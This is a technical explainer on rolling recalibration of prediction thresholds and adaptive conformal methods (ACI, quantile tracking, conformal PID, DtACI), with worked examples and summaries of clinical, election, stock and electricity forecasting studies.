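Rolling recalibration means repeatedly refitting the threshold on the most recent outcomes. It is useful because developers rarely know when a model's users or the world will change, so they can't schedule refits around those changes. The main choice is the window W, the number of recent outcomes used in each refit. A shorter window lets the threshold adapt faster but makes it noisier.

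### What each refit changes

For prediction sets, the developer applies the split conformal rule to the last W scores. With W = 500 and a 90% target, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. When a new outcome arrives, its score enters the window and the oldest score leaves. The developer can refit the threshold after every outcome or on a fixed schedule, such as monthly.

For stated probabilities, most rolling corrections work on the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)):

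corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

The developer chooses a and b to maximize the likelihood of the last W outcomes. A full refit also re-estimates the prediction model.

| Correction | Numbers to estimate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept only (b = 1) | 1 | Shifts all log-odds by the same amount |
| Temperature (a = 0) | 1 | Stretches or shrinks all log-odds around zero |
| Intercept and slope (Platt scaling) | 2 | Does both |
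| Full refit | Every coefficient | Can also change which cases rank as riskier |

An intercept suits a change in how common the event is. An intercept shift that raises a prediction of 77% to 89% also raises 50% to 71% and 95% to 98%. Temperature scaling can't make that correction for a yes-or-no event because it leaves 50% unchanged. It suits a model that has become too confident across all its predictions.

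*On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) states that neither Platt scaling nor temperature scaling alters a model's accuracy, which is true of temperature scaling when the model picks the most probable answer. But Platt scaling also fits an intercept, and a new intercept can move cases across a fixed cutoff and change decisions.

### How long a window takes to catch up

In the running example, the mean score jumps from 1 to 2 and the miss rate at the old threshold jumps from 10% to 31.6%. Suppose the developer refits after every outcome. Once k new outcomes have arrived, a fraction f = k/W of the window comes from the new distribution. Ignoring sampling noise, the threshold q solves

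(1−f) e^(−q) + f e^(−q/2) = 0.1.

The miss rate on new cases is u = e^(−q/2). Substituting it gives (1−f)u² + fu = 0.1, or

f = (0.1 − u²)/(u − u²).

For a window of 500:

| New outcomes | Share of the window | Threshold | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.303 | 31.6% |
| 125 | 25% | 2.899 | 23.5% |
| 250 | 50% | 3.534 | 17.1% |
| 375 | 75% | 4.113 | 12.8% |
| 500 | 100% | 4.605 | 10.0% |

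Setting u = 0.15 gives f = 0.608, so the miss rate falls to 15% after about 304 outcomes. It reaches 10% only when the last old score leaves the window. Over the 500 outcomes this takes, the system makes about 42 more misses than it should, compared with 108 if it had kept the stale threshold.

A short window makes the threshold noisy. With 500 scores, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points even when the model's errors don't drift. Because a moving window keeps replacing its scores, the miss rate varies above and below the target, and these deviations mostly average out over time. With a threshold fitted once, they don't.

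Both the delay and the number of extra misses are proportional to W, while the noise shrinks only with its square root:

| Window | Outcomes until the miss rate is 15% | Extra misses in total | Steady noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 500 | 304 | 42 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1,216 | 168 | 0.7 |

Refitting on a schedule adds to the delay. Suppose 500 outcomes arrive each month and the developer refits at the end of the month on that month's outcomes. If the change comes on the first day, the miss rate stays at 31.6% all month, which adds 108 misses. If it comes in the middle, the miss rate is 31.6% for the remaining 250 outcomes. Half the outcomes used in the refit then predate the change, so the miss rate is 17.1% throughout the next month, and the extra misses over both months total 89. Averaged over all possible days, the change causes 96 extra misses, more than twice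 as many as with a moving window of the same size. The miss rate takes between 304 and 804 outcomes to fall to 15% or below.

### Choosing the window under gradual drift

When scores drift steadily, a threshold computed from the last W outcomes reflects the distribution of about W/2 outcomes ago. If the mean score grows by 10% per 500 outcomes, a window of 500 gives a threshold about 5% too low. This raises the miss rate by 1.2 percentage points, roughly as much as the noise. A window of about 440 minimizes the sum of the squared lag error and the squared noise. If the drift is half as fast, the best window is about 700, because it grows with the two-thirds power of the time scores take to drift by a given amount.

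*Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (Halkiewicz, 2026) derives the same exponent for time-series forecasts. If the distribution changes smoothly by a fixed amount over a series of length T, the best window length is proportional to T^(2/3). On six real series and 93 from a forecasting competition, the exponent estimated from the best windows was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.81. Rolling windows beat the full history in 86% of comparisons. The median improvement was 12.3% on the Winkler score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width.

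The paper also claims to prove that no conformal method can achieve a better rate. The claim looks too strong for average coverage, because noise in the threshold nearly cancels when averaged over many possible windows. But the two-thirds rule fits the miss rate of the single threshold in use.

Nobody knows in advance how fast errors will drift, so Halkiewicz recommends testing a range of window lengths on past errors and keeping the one with the best Winkler score, though it may not suit the next change. In simulations from *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), very short windows gave coverage that strayed from the target, while very long windows still included outdated errors, which made the intervals too wide.

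More elaborate ways of selecting past cases haven't clearly done better. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, gave more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one and adaptively updated the target level. On real language-model outputs, this combined method performed about as well as a medium-length window. The developer doesn't have to choose a window, but tests designed in advance to favor the weights showed no consistent gain over an adaptive method with an ordinary window. *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (2026) presents a method that tracks several economic states, but recommends simple rolling calibration for series such as daily asset returns, where the simple method performs at least as well with much less computation.

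### Decaying weights and their coverage bound

A window gives full weight to every outcome inside it and none to older ones. Exponential decay reduces the weight gradually, giving an outcome j steps old a weight of ρ^j, with ρ slightly below 1.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved what such weights do to coverage. Their method gives each past case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and gives the new case a weight of 1, as if its score were infinite. The threshold is the smallest score at which the cases up to and including it carry at least 1−α of the total weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary split conformal rule. For any data,

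coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃_i d_i, where w̃_i = w_i/(w_1 + … + w_n + 1).

Here d_i measures how much the order matters, as the total variation distance between the sequence of scores and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, every d_i is zero, so the weights don't reduce coverage. If they aren't, low weights on the cases least similar to the new one limit the loss of coverage. The developer has to fix the weights before seeing the data. A moving window is a special case with weights of 1 inside the window and 0 outside.

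For independent cases, the bound limits the coverage shortfall under both gradual and abrupt change. If the distribution moves by at most ε per step in total variation, coverage falls short by at most 2ε/(1−ρ), which is two percentage points when ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001. If the distribution changed abruptly k outcomes ago, the shortfall is at most ρ^k, however large the change. With ρ = 0.99, this limit takes 230 outcomes to fall to 10 points, but the actual shortfall in the running example is about one point by then.

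Lower weights also add noise because they reduce the effective sample size, (Σw_i)²/Σw_i². For a long history this approaches (1+ρ)/(1−ρ), so ρ = 0.996 is about as noisy as a window of 500. With these weights, the miss rate in the running example falls to 15% after 234 outcomes instead of 304, and the change causes 36 extra misses instead of 42. But the old scores always keep some weight, so the miss rate is still 11.4% after 500 outcomes.

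Barber and colleagues tested decaying weights with ρ = 0.99 on simulated streams of 2,000 cases, with a coverage target of 90%. Equal weights on the whole history gave average coverage of 83.5% on a stream with two abrupt changes and 83.8% on one with gradual drift. Decaying weights raised these averages to 88.4% and 88.8%. On a stream without drift, they widened the intervals by only about 2%.

The researchers also predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0% and made the intervals 7% wider. When they also used the weights to fit the prediction model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than the unweighted method's. Updating the model can therefore make the intervals narrower, whereas recalibration alone has to widen them to compensate for worse predictions.

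### Why simple corrections often beat a full refit

Hospitals have tested rolling updates for longer than most other users of AI because death rates change as treatments and patients do. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared five strategies on data from American lung transplants. They used 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009 to fit a model that predicts death within a year of transplant, then updated it every quarter on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first period to 13.2% in the second.

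The table shows the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, so lower is better. It also shows the calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. The closed test is a series of statistical tests used to choose between no update, a recalibration and a full refit.

| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score, one-quarter window | Slope, one-quarter window | Slope, eight-quarter window |
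|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Closed test | 7.2 on average | 0.116 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.02 | 0.76 |

Refitting the full model on one quarter of data gave a Brier score no better than leaving the model alone, and a much worse calibration slope. The slope was 0.02, which means that the differences between the predicted risks were almost all noise. A quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each of the 15 coefficients. With eight quarters of data, the full refit matched the simple corrections on the Brier score.

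In large samples, fitting p parameters to n outcomes raises the average log loss on new cases by about p/(2n). With 456 patients, that is 0.001 for an intercept and 0.016 for 15 coefficients, and the actual increase is larger because there were so few deaths. A full refit helps only when the relation between predictors and outcome has changed enough to outweigh this increase. If the event has mostly just become rarer or more common, updating the intercept is enough.

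*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a COVID-19 survival calculator at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. The team built the calculator with data from 7,346 patients in the first weeks of the pandemic and tracked its performance on 25,677 later patients. They moved a 2,000-patient window forward 500 patients at a time and updated the model whenever its calibration error exceeded 0.03. The error was the average gap between predicted survival and a smoothed estimate of observed survival.

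Without updates, the error over the later patients was 0.119. Updating the intercept reduced it to 0.021, updating the intercept and slope reduced it to 0.016, and re-estimating the coefficients reduced it to 0.014. Survival had risen from 77.0% to 89.1%, about as much as the original error, so most of that error came from the change in average survival. The model's ability to rank patients by risk barely changed. With 2,000 patients in the window, re-estimating the coefficients no longer made the results worse, but it helped little.

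Levy and colleagues waited 28 days for each patient's outcome before using it. They criticize the transplant study for skipping this step. That study updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, although the first group's one-year survival would not yet have been known. Its comparison between strategies is still informative, but its results overstate how well any of them would keep up with drift.

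### Ten years of surgical predictions

*Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that looks at subgroups, using 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Its models, trained on data from 2013, predicted death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days and were evaluated every quarter from 2014 to 2023. A drift detector, rather than a schedule, triggered the updates and selected the window of recent cases. A statistical test then chose the simplest adequate correction.

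Over the ten years, the procedure recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. This kept the mortality and pneumonia models calibrated but didn't restore their accuracy. The readmission model recovered both calibration and accuracy, but it detected a smaller share of actual readmissions than it had at the start. This is probably because readmissions fell from 9.3% to 7.3% of cases, so recalibration lowered the predicted risks and moved patients below the 8.8% cutoff for flagging them.

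The updates had mixed effects on subgroups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white patients, and recalibration improved it for both groups without closing the gap. For readmission, recalibration returned the accuracy gap between women and men to near its original size. The original pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men and stayed stable for women, which made calibration more similar between the two groups. Recalibration helped men more and restored the earlier difference. Men made up 91% of the cases and largely determined the correction, just as the larger task largely determines a pooled threshold.

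Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory, and they tested many trends without adjusting for the number of tests. The study shows that applying the same correction to everyone can narrow, widen or leave unchanged the gaps between groups, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often each happens.

### Updating after every outcome with a Bayesian correction

A developer can keep a running estimate of the correction and adjust it after each new outcome, rather than discarding old outcomes. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) describes how to do this for the intercept and slope with online logistic regression. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (2021), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues started with a bell-shaped prior for the intercept and slope, centered on the initial correction, and used Bayes' theorem to update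 it after each outcome or small batch. A narrow prior keeps the correction close to the original until there is strong evidence against it.

The basic version assumes one correction is right for the whole period, so old outcomes never lose weight. A second version allows a small chance at each step that the right correction jumps, so it gives older outcomes less weight.

For the basic version, Feng and colleagues proved that the average log loss exceeds the unchanged model's by at most an amount of order (d/T) ln(1 + T/d), where d is the number of parameters in the correction and T is the number of outcomes. This bound holds for any sequence of data and shrinks toward zero as T grows. The bound for the version with jumps has an extra term that doesn't shrink, because that version allows for change.

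They tested the basic version and the version with jumps on 108,002 admissions to a San Francisco hospital system between 2012 and 2020, predicting chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. On a calibration index where zero is perfect, the unchanged model averaged 1.53, the basic version 0.69 and the version with jumps 0.45. Blending the original model with one they refitted at regular intervals gave the best results overall. The blend ranked patients as well as the refitted model alone and was better calibrated.

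The guarantee covers the average over the whole period and all patients, so the updated model can be worse than the original for a while, or for one subgroup throughout. In a simulation with a 20% minority, a single correction with jumps left a calibration error of 0.59 in the minority and 0.18 in the majority. Adjusting the two groups separately lowered the minority's error to 0.50 and raised the majority's to 0.23.

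### When recent outcomes are a poor guide

**Seasonal swings.** Rolling recalibration assumes that the near future resembles the recent past. Suppose the mean score in the running example alternates between 1 and 2 every 500 outcomes. If a developer refits the threshold at each change of season, using only data from the season just ended, the threshold is always wrong, and the miss rate is 31.6% in the hard season and 1% in the easy one. A moving window of 500 outcomes averages 18.4% in the hard season and 3.8% in the easy one, or 11.1% overall. A single fixed threshold fitted to both seasons gives 17.1% and 2.9%, which meets the 10% target overall. A moving window of 100 stays closer to the target in both seasons, at 11.7% and 8.8%, but is noisier.

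In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) found that recalibrating on recent data can make predictions worse. They used British health records to predict COVID-19 deaths among a million adults with a model fitted to the first wave of 2020. After they refitted its baseline risk on the quiet months from August to October, its calibration intercept in the winter wave was 3.16, which corresponds to about 24 times as many deaths as predicted. Without any update, the intercept was 0.56, or about 1.8 times as many deaths as predicted, because the first wave was a better guide to the winter than the autumn was. A full refit on the same autumn data had an intercept of −0.04, close to the ideal of zero. It included regional case rates as a predictor, which the simple correction couldn't add. When a measurable factor drives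 the changes in error, adding it to the model is better than changing the recalibration window.

A stream that alternates between topics causes the same trouble over shorter periods. A short window fills with the latest topic, which has the same effect as fitting the threshold only on the latest task.

After a model update, a window of stored scores mixes the old version with the new one, and the lag calculation applies in full. A developer who has stored the inputs and outcomes can avoid this by rescoring the window with the new version, as with any other buffer. If a vendor changes the model without notice, the developer has to find the boundary between versions in the scores. *SPACE* (2026) describes a method that compares the newest block of scores with older ones, extending the window backward step by step until a statistical test finds a difference. This reduces the lag but doesn't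 remove it, because the newest block must contain enough outcomes from the new version for the test to work.

When events are rare, the precision of recalibration depends more on the number of events in the window than on the number of cases. If 1% of patients die, a window of 2,000 patients contains about 20 deaths, and an intercept fitted to it typically misstates the risk by about 22% in relative terms. Prediction sets with a 99% coverage target have the same problem. With 500 calibration scores, their true miss rate has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points around the 1% target.

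Full refits can become impossible. Tanner and colleagues simulated a new treatment given first to older people and to the 5% of people with a certain illness. With 1,000 new patients a month, some combinations of illness and treatment often had too few events to estimate the model. A refit was feasible in 5% of the simulated data sets at the first update after the treatment was introduced, 25% at the second and 32% at the third. In simulations where nothing changed, every kind of update made calibration slightly worse than leaving the model alone.

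### A rolling refit raises no alarm

Rolling recalibration restores coverage but raises no alert that coverage had fallen. In the running example, the miss rate is back at 10% after 500 outcomes, and the only lasting sign of the change is that the threshold has doubled. For a classifier scored by the negative logarithm of the probability, the minimum probability for including an answer has fallen from 10% to 1%, so a set can now hold up to a hundred answers instead of ten. If the cause was a broken data feed, users receive much less informative sets while the coverage figures look normal. Plotting the threshold and the average set size makes a large change visible, but a plot has no defined false-alarm rate, and someone has to check it.

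## Adaptive conformal methods

A rolling refit computes the threshold from stored scores, without using whether the resulting sets covered the outcomes. Adaptive conformal methods raise the threshold after every miss and lower it slightly after every covered outcome, so a persistent excess of misses pushes the threshold up until the excess ends, whatever caused it. Their coverage guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one that an adversary picks, but it concerns only the average over a long run, and a useless procedure can satisfy it too.

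### The update, step by step

Gibbs and Candès introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI) in 2021. The target miss rate α stays fixed, but ACI fits the threshold at a working level α(t) that changes after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the prediction set missed the outcome and 0 if it covered it, and γ is the step size. The threshold is the usual split conformal one for a miss rate of α(t), computed from a calibration set or a moving window of recent scores. Lowering α(t) raises the threshold and makes the set larger.

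With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size in the paper's experiments, a miss lowers the working level by 0.0045 and a covered outcome raises it by 0.0005. Nine covered outcomes therefore cancel one miss. With 500 calibration scores, the first few steps might look like this:

| Case | Working level | Threshold (rank among the 500 scores) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 451st | Miss |
| 2 | 0.0955 | 454th | Covered |
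| 3 | 0.0960 | 453rd | Covered |
| 4 | 0.0965 | 453rd | Miss |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 455th | |

The update requires each outcome before the next prediction, but in many deployments the outcome isn't available by then. Gibbs and Candès also tried replacing err(t) with a weighted average of recent misses, which made the working level move more smoothly but gave almost identical results.

### Why average misses approach the target

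The proof has two steps. The first shows that the working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If the level falls below zero, ACI outputs a set that contains every candidate, which can't miss, so the next update raises the level. One update lowers the level by less than γ, so it never gets below −γ. If the level rises above 1, ACI outputs an empty set, which always misses, and the same argument in reverse keeps the level below 1 + γ.

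The second step adds up all the updates from the first outcome to outcome T:

α(T+1) = α(1) + γ(αT − number of misses).

Rearranging gives

average miss rate − α = (α(1) − α(T+1)) / (γT).

Because α(T+1) stays within its range, the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT),

which shrinks to zero as T grows. The argument uses no assumption about the data or the model, and the bound holds for every sequence with certainty.

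The bound on coverage error is weak early on. With α(1) = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it equals 181/T after T outcomes, or 18 percentage points at 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 points at 10,000. A service that collects 100 outcomes a day would need more than three months to reach 10,000.

The bound is much tighter for miss rates above the target, which usually matter more. Since the working level can't fall below −0.005, the number of misses can never exceed 10% of the outcomes by more than (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21. After 1,000 outcomes, the average miss rate is therefore at most 12.1%. The 18-point bound applies to miss rates below the target, where it has no effect because a miss rate can't be more than 10 points below 10%.

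The cap of 21 excess misses depends on the working level when the count starts. If a long easy period has raised that level to 0.6, the cap is 121.

To describe the method's typical behavior, Gibbs and Candès analyze a simplified version without random noise. In this version, the gap between the miss rate and the target is multiplied by 1 − cγ after each outcome, where c measures how strongly the miss rate responds to the working level. With c = 1 and γ = 0.005, the gap halves every 139 outcomes.

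### Infinite sets and frozen calibration scores

ACI can limit excess misses so firmly only because it is allowed to output a set that contains every possible answer. This set is an infinite interval for a numerical forecast and the full list of labels for a classifier, and neither gives the user any information about the case.

These sets become common when the calibration scores are frozen. In the running example, suppose ACI keeps using 200 scores from before the change, when the mean was 1. The largest of these scores averages about 5.9, and ACI can't set a finite threshold above it. If the mean score rises to 3, the correct threshold is 6.908, which exceeds this limit. The highest finite threshold would miss about 14% of outcomes, so at least 29% of the sets have to contain every possible outcome to bring the average miss rate down to 10%.

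Frozen scores also cause problems below that ceiling. When the mean doubles, the correct threshold rises to 4.605, which only 1% of the old scores exceed, so the working level has to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. With a large calibration set and γ = 0.005, the miss rate on ACI's average path falls to 15% after about 125 outcomes, and the change causes only 18 extra misses in total. But at a working level of 0.01, a single miss lowers the level by almost half. The standard deviation of the true miss rate grows from 1.5 percentage points before the change to 3.4 after it, and the level sometimes falls below zero, which produces an infinite set.

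Calibrating on a moving window removes the ceiling. As new scores fill the window, the right working level returns toward 0.1.

### Stocks and election night

In the stock-volatility test, Gibbs and Candès combined ACI with a window of 1,250 trading days. On the four stocks where the window alone failed, ACI's coverage over 500-day stretches stayed within the range expected if each day independently had a 10% chance of a miss. ACI also did well on the other eight stocks.

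The choice of score affected the results because a good score leaves less drift for the feedback to correct. The successful version divided each forecast error by the predicted volatility, which kept the distribution of scores fairly steady. With undivided errors, coverage swung much further from 90%, and it took a larger step size to fix this even partly.

In a second test, the researchers predicted Joe Biden's votes in about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. They ordered the counties by time zone, from east to west, to imitate the order of results on election night. Coverage with a fixed working level dropped sharply when the time zone changed. ACI's coverage over 300-county stretches stayed close to 90%.

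Researchers have begun to apply adaptive conformal methods to language models. *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) forecasts how many tokens a model will use on real conversations and reports that an adaptive conformal method restores coverage under a shift, although the accompanying software does not yet run that method.

### Tracking the threshold directly

The same feedback can act on the threshold q itself:

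q(t+1) = q(t) + η(err(t) − α)

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call this quantile tracking. It needs no calibration set after the start, and the threshold is always finite. If every score lies between −b and b and the threshold starts at zero, the average miss rate differs from α by at most (b + η)/(ηT). The developer doesn't need to know b. The proof resembles ACI's. When the threshold is above b, no miss can occur, so the next update lowers it.

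With b = 10 and η = 0.05, the bound is 20 points at 1,000 outcomes, so it is as weak early on as ACI's. ACI is threshold tracking applied to each score's rank among the earlier scores. Ranks always lie between 0 and 1, so ACI's guarantee also covers unbounded scores. Converting scores to ranks is also why ACI can produce infinite sets.

In the running example, take η = 0.05. A miss raises the threshold by 0.045 and a covered outcome lowers it by 0.005. Just after the mean score doubles, the miss rate is 31.6%, so the threshold rises by an average of 0.05 × (0.316 − 0.1) = 0.011 per outcome. As it rises, misses become rarer and the rise slows. Ignoring noise, the threshold follows

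dq/dt = η(e^(−q/2) − 0.1).

Solving this equation gives the number of outcomes until the miss rate has fallen to u:

t = (20/η) × [ln(1 − 0.1/0.316) − ln(1 − 0.1/u)].

For u = 0.15 and η = 0.05, t is about 287. The miss rate is 12.4% after 500 outcomes and 10.6% after 1,000, and it approaches 10% without reaching it.

Random misses keep the threshold moving even without drift. When the step size η is small, the true miss rate varies around its target α with a standard deviation of about √(η f α(1−α)/2), where f is the density of the scores at the threshold. This density is 0.1 before the change and 0.05 after it.

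| Step η | Outcomes until the miss rate is 15% | Extra misses in total | Noise before the change (points) | Noise after it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 575 | 92 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 287 | 46 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 144 | 23 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Doubling η halves the delay and the extra misses but makes the noise about 40% larger. The extra misses always equal the required rise in the threshold divided by η.

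A moving window of 500 has nearly the same trade-off between speed and noise, with 304 outcomes, 42 extra misses and 1.3 points of noise. Threshold tracking is therefore no faster than a window with similar noise on an abrupt change like this one. It has an advantage when recent errors are a poor guide to the next ones. In the seasonal example, the window missed 11.1% of outcomes overall because its threshold always lagged behind the changing errors. Threshold tracking would average 10% over many seasons, though it would still miss too often in the hard ones. Like a rolling refit, it can also hide drift from a monitor that counts misses.

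The threshold rises faster than it falls. If the mean score halves instead of doubling, the miss rate drops to 1%. The threshold can fall by at most 0.005 per outcome, so the miss rate takes about 220 outcomes to climb back to 5%, and users get needlessly large sets in the meantime.

The step η is in the units of the score, so a value that suits forecasts in degrees won't suit forecasts in dollars. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the largest score in a recent window. In the running example, a window of 500 would make η about 0.68. The miss rate would fall to 15% after about 21 outcomes, but with five to six percentage points of persistent noise. Their default suits streams that change quickly but is too jumpy for stable ones.

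### The integral and forecasting terms of PID control

Engineers often regulate a quantity, such as the temperature of an oven, with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. It combines a response to the current error, a response to the accumulated error and a term that anticipates the next one. Conformal PID control uses the same three parts:

q(t+1) = g(t) + η(err(t) − α) + r(E(t))

Threshold tracking is the case where g(t) = q(t) and r = 0. In the integral term, E(t) is the number of misses so far in excess of the target, and r is a function that grows steeply when E(t) gets large. The default is a tangent curve,

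r = K tan(E(t) ln t / (Ct)),

which becomes infinite once the expression in brackets reaches π/2. This forces the set to cover, so the long-run guarantee holds even for unbounded scores. It tolerates large errors first. With C = 1, the correction reaches infinity after about 227 excess misses in the first 1,000 outcomes, or about 1,700 in the first 10,000.

Angelopoulos and colleagues forecast Google's share price with a deliberately small η. The integral term steadied coverage for most of the series, but coverage began to swing again toward the end. They attribute this partly to the term summing errors over the whole history, which lets old and new errors cancel. Summing over a recent window would avoid this.

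The forecasting term g(t) comes from a second model, the scorecaster, which predicts the next threshold from past errors and any other useful data. The scorecaster was most useful for forecasting COVID-19 deaths in California four weeks ahead. The base forecast came from the combined model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. At a target of 80% coverage, that model's intervals missed eight times in ten weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21, compared with three times when conformal PID was applied. Most states had their waves at about the same time, so the scorecaster could learn from errors in other states. Ten weeks in one state is a small sample, but Angelopoulos and colleagues report similar improvements elsewhere.

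A scorecaster can also do harm. If the errors contain no predictable pattern, its forecasts only add noise. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Error-Quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, compared it with threshold tracking on electricity demand in New South Wales, using three base forecasters. Coverage was within 0.2 points of the 90% target in every case, but the average widths of the intervals differed enormously (demand runs from 0 to 1):

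| Base forecaster | Threshold tracking | Conformal PID |
|---|---|---|
| Prophet (trend and seasons) | 0.433 | 0.207 |
| Autoregression (recent values) | 0.133 | 0.434 |
| Theta (long- and short-term trends) | 0.081 | 0.413 |

Conformal PID halved the interval width for the worst forecaster but increased it fivefold for the best. Its scorecaster also received data on prices and on demand in a neighboring state, which made up for what Prophet lacked. Threshold tracking with Theta gave far narrower intervals than conformal PID with any forecaster, so improving the base forecaster would have achieved more than correcting its intervals.

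### How large the step should be

The best step size, γ, depends on how fast the errors drift. Gibbs and Candès (2021) derive a bound on ACI's mean squared coverage error that is lowest at γ = √(2d), where d is the average change in the right working level per outcome. Their usual γ of 0.005 is best when that level moves by a total of 0.0125 per 1,000 outcomes. If it moves by 0.1, the best γ is 0.014. The derivation assumes frozen calibration scores and a simplified model of the drift. In practice, nobody knows d, and it may change.

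Shrinking the step over time suits a stream that doesn't drift. The noise fades as the step shrinks, and for independent cases from one distribution, the coverage of each set converges to the target. But the method also adapts more slowly to any later drift. In the running example, if η equals 1/√t and the mean doubles after 10,000 outcomes, when the step has shrunk to 0.01, the miss rate takes about 1,490 more outcomes to fall to 15%.

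Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, tested threshold tracking on four simulated streams, using fixed steps of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 and two decaying schedules. In one stream, the standard deviation of the noise jumped from 0.5 to 2 and then to 3.5. The others had a bias that grew steadily from zero, slowly growing noise or no drift. No step was best on all four. Large fixed steps followed the changes but made the threshold erratic when nothing changed. Small and decaying steps lagged, most visibly after the jumps. At the first jump, the right threshold rises by about 2.5, so a step of 0.01 causes roughly 250 extra misses and a step of 0.1 causes 25.

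A developer can run ACI with several steps at once instead of choosing one. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) propose dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), which runs eight copies of ACI with steps that double from 0.001 to 0.128. The copies are called experts, and DtACI uses a weighted average of their working levels.

After each outcome, DtACI computes the highest working level at which the set would have covered that outcome. It then penalizes each expert in proportion to the distance between the expert's level and this one. With a 90% target, the penalty is 0.9 times the distance if the expert's level was too high, which means a miss, and 0.1 times the distance if it was too low, which means an unnecessarily large set. DtACI multiplies the expert's weight by e^(−2.76 × penalty), where the constant 2.76 is tuned for stretches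 of 500 outcomes. It then redistributes 0.1% of the total weight equally among the experts.

The redistribution keeps every expert available. Without it, a large step that had performed badly for years would need a very long time to regain influence. If an expert at the minimum weight begins to incur a penalty 0.01 smaller per outcome than the leader's, the redistribution lets its weight match the leader's after about 325 outcomes. A difference of 0.01 is substantial, because even an ideal working level incurs a penalty of 0.045 on average.

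Gibbs and Candès compared DtACI with AgACI, an earlier method that also combines several step sizes but gives old and new performance similar weight. In a simulation, the shifts started small, grew twentyfold and then became small again. AgACI was slow to raise its step size in the second phase and never lowered it in the third, where its coverage errors were large. DtACI adjusted both times. When nothing drifted, DtACI was slightly worse because it can't reduce its step size to zero. The two were nearly identical on real stock and COVID-19 data, so the extra adaptivity helps mainly when the speed of drift changes.

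DtACI loses the exact long-run guarantee. Its long-run average miss rate can differ slightly from the target unless the rates at which it reweights and redistributes shrink to zero, which would again make it slow to adapt. This bias was negligible in the tests.

### Updates that use more than misses

An ordinary update treats a narrow miss and a huge one alike. Wu and colleagues' error-quantified update also uses the distance between the score s and the threshold:

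q(t+1) = q(t) + η[err(t) − α + (s − q) f′(s − q)]

Here f is a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and f′ is its slope. With the paper's standard curve, the extra term peaks at 0.22 when the score and the threshold differ by about 1.5 and shrinks for larger gaps, so one extreme outcome can't move the threshold very far.

The comparison covered stock prices, electricity demand, temperatures and simulated data with abrupt changes. Coverage with the new update stayed between 89.5% and 90.1%. With autoregressive forecasts, the new update produced intervals that were on average 41% narrower than those from threshold tracking on Google's share price, 10% narrower on Amazon's and 3% narrower on the simulated data. Wu and colleagues chose step sizes for each data set and published the best results, so the figures reflect each method's performance with a well-chosen step size.

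The extra term weakens the guarantee because its average can be nonzero, and the miss rate then settles away from the target by that amount. In the running example before any change, most scores lie well below the threshold, so the term keeps pulling the threshold down. With the standard curve and small steps, the threshold would settle near 1.56, where the sets miss 21% of outcomes. The bias didn't appear in the paper's tests, and the bound shows that flattening the curve limits it. A developer should match the curve to the scale of the scores and check coverage before relying on this update.

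Other work improves the scores used to set the threshold. If the prediction model keeps learning, its old errors come from outdated versions and may be a poor guide to the current one's errors. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* therefore recomputes every error in the window after each outcome. It calculates the error the current model would have made on each past case if it had not been trained on that case, then applies ACI to the results. The paper reports intervals up to about 30% narrower than those of existing online methods.

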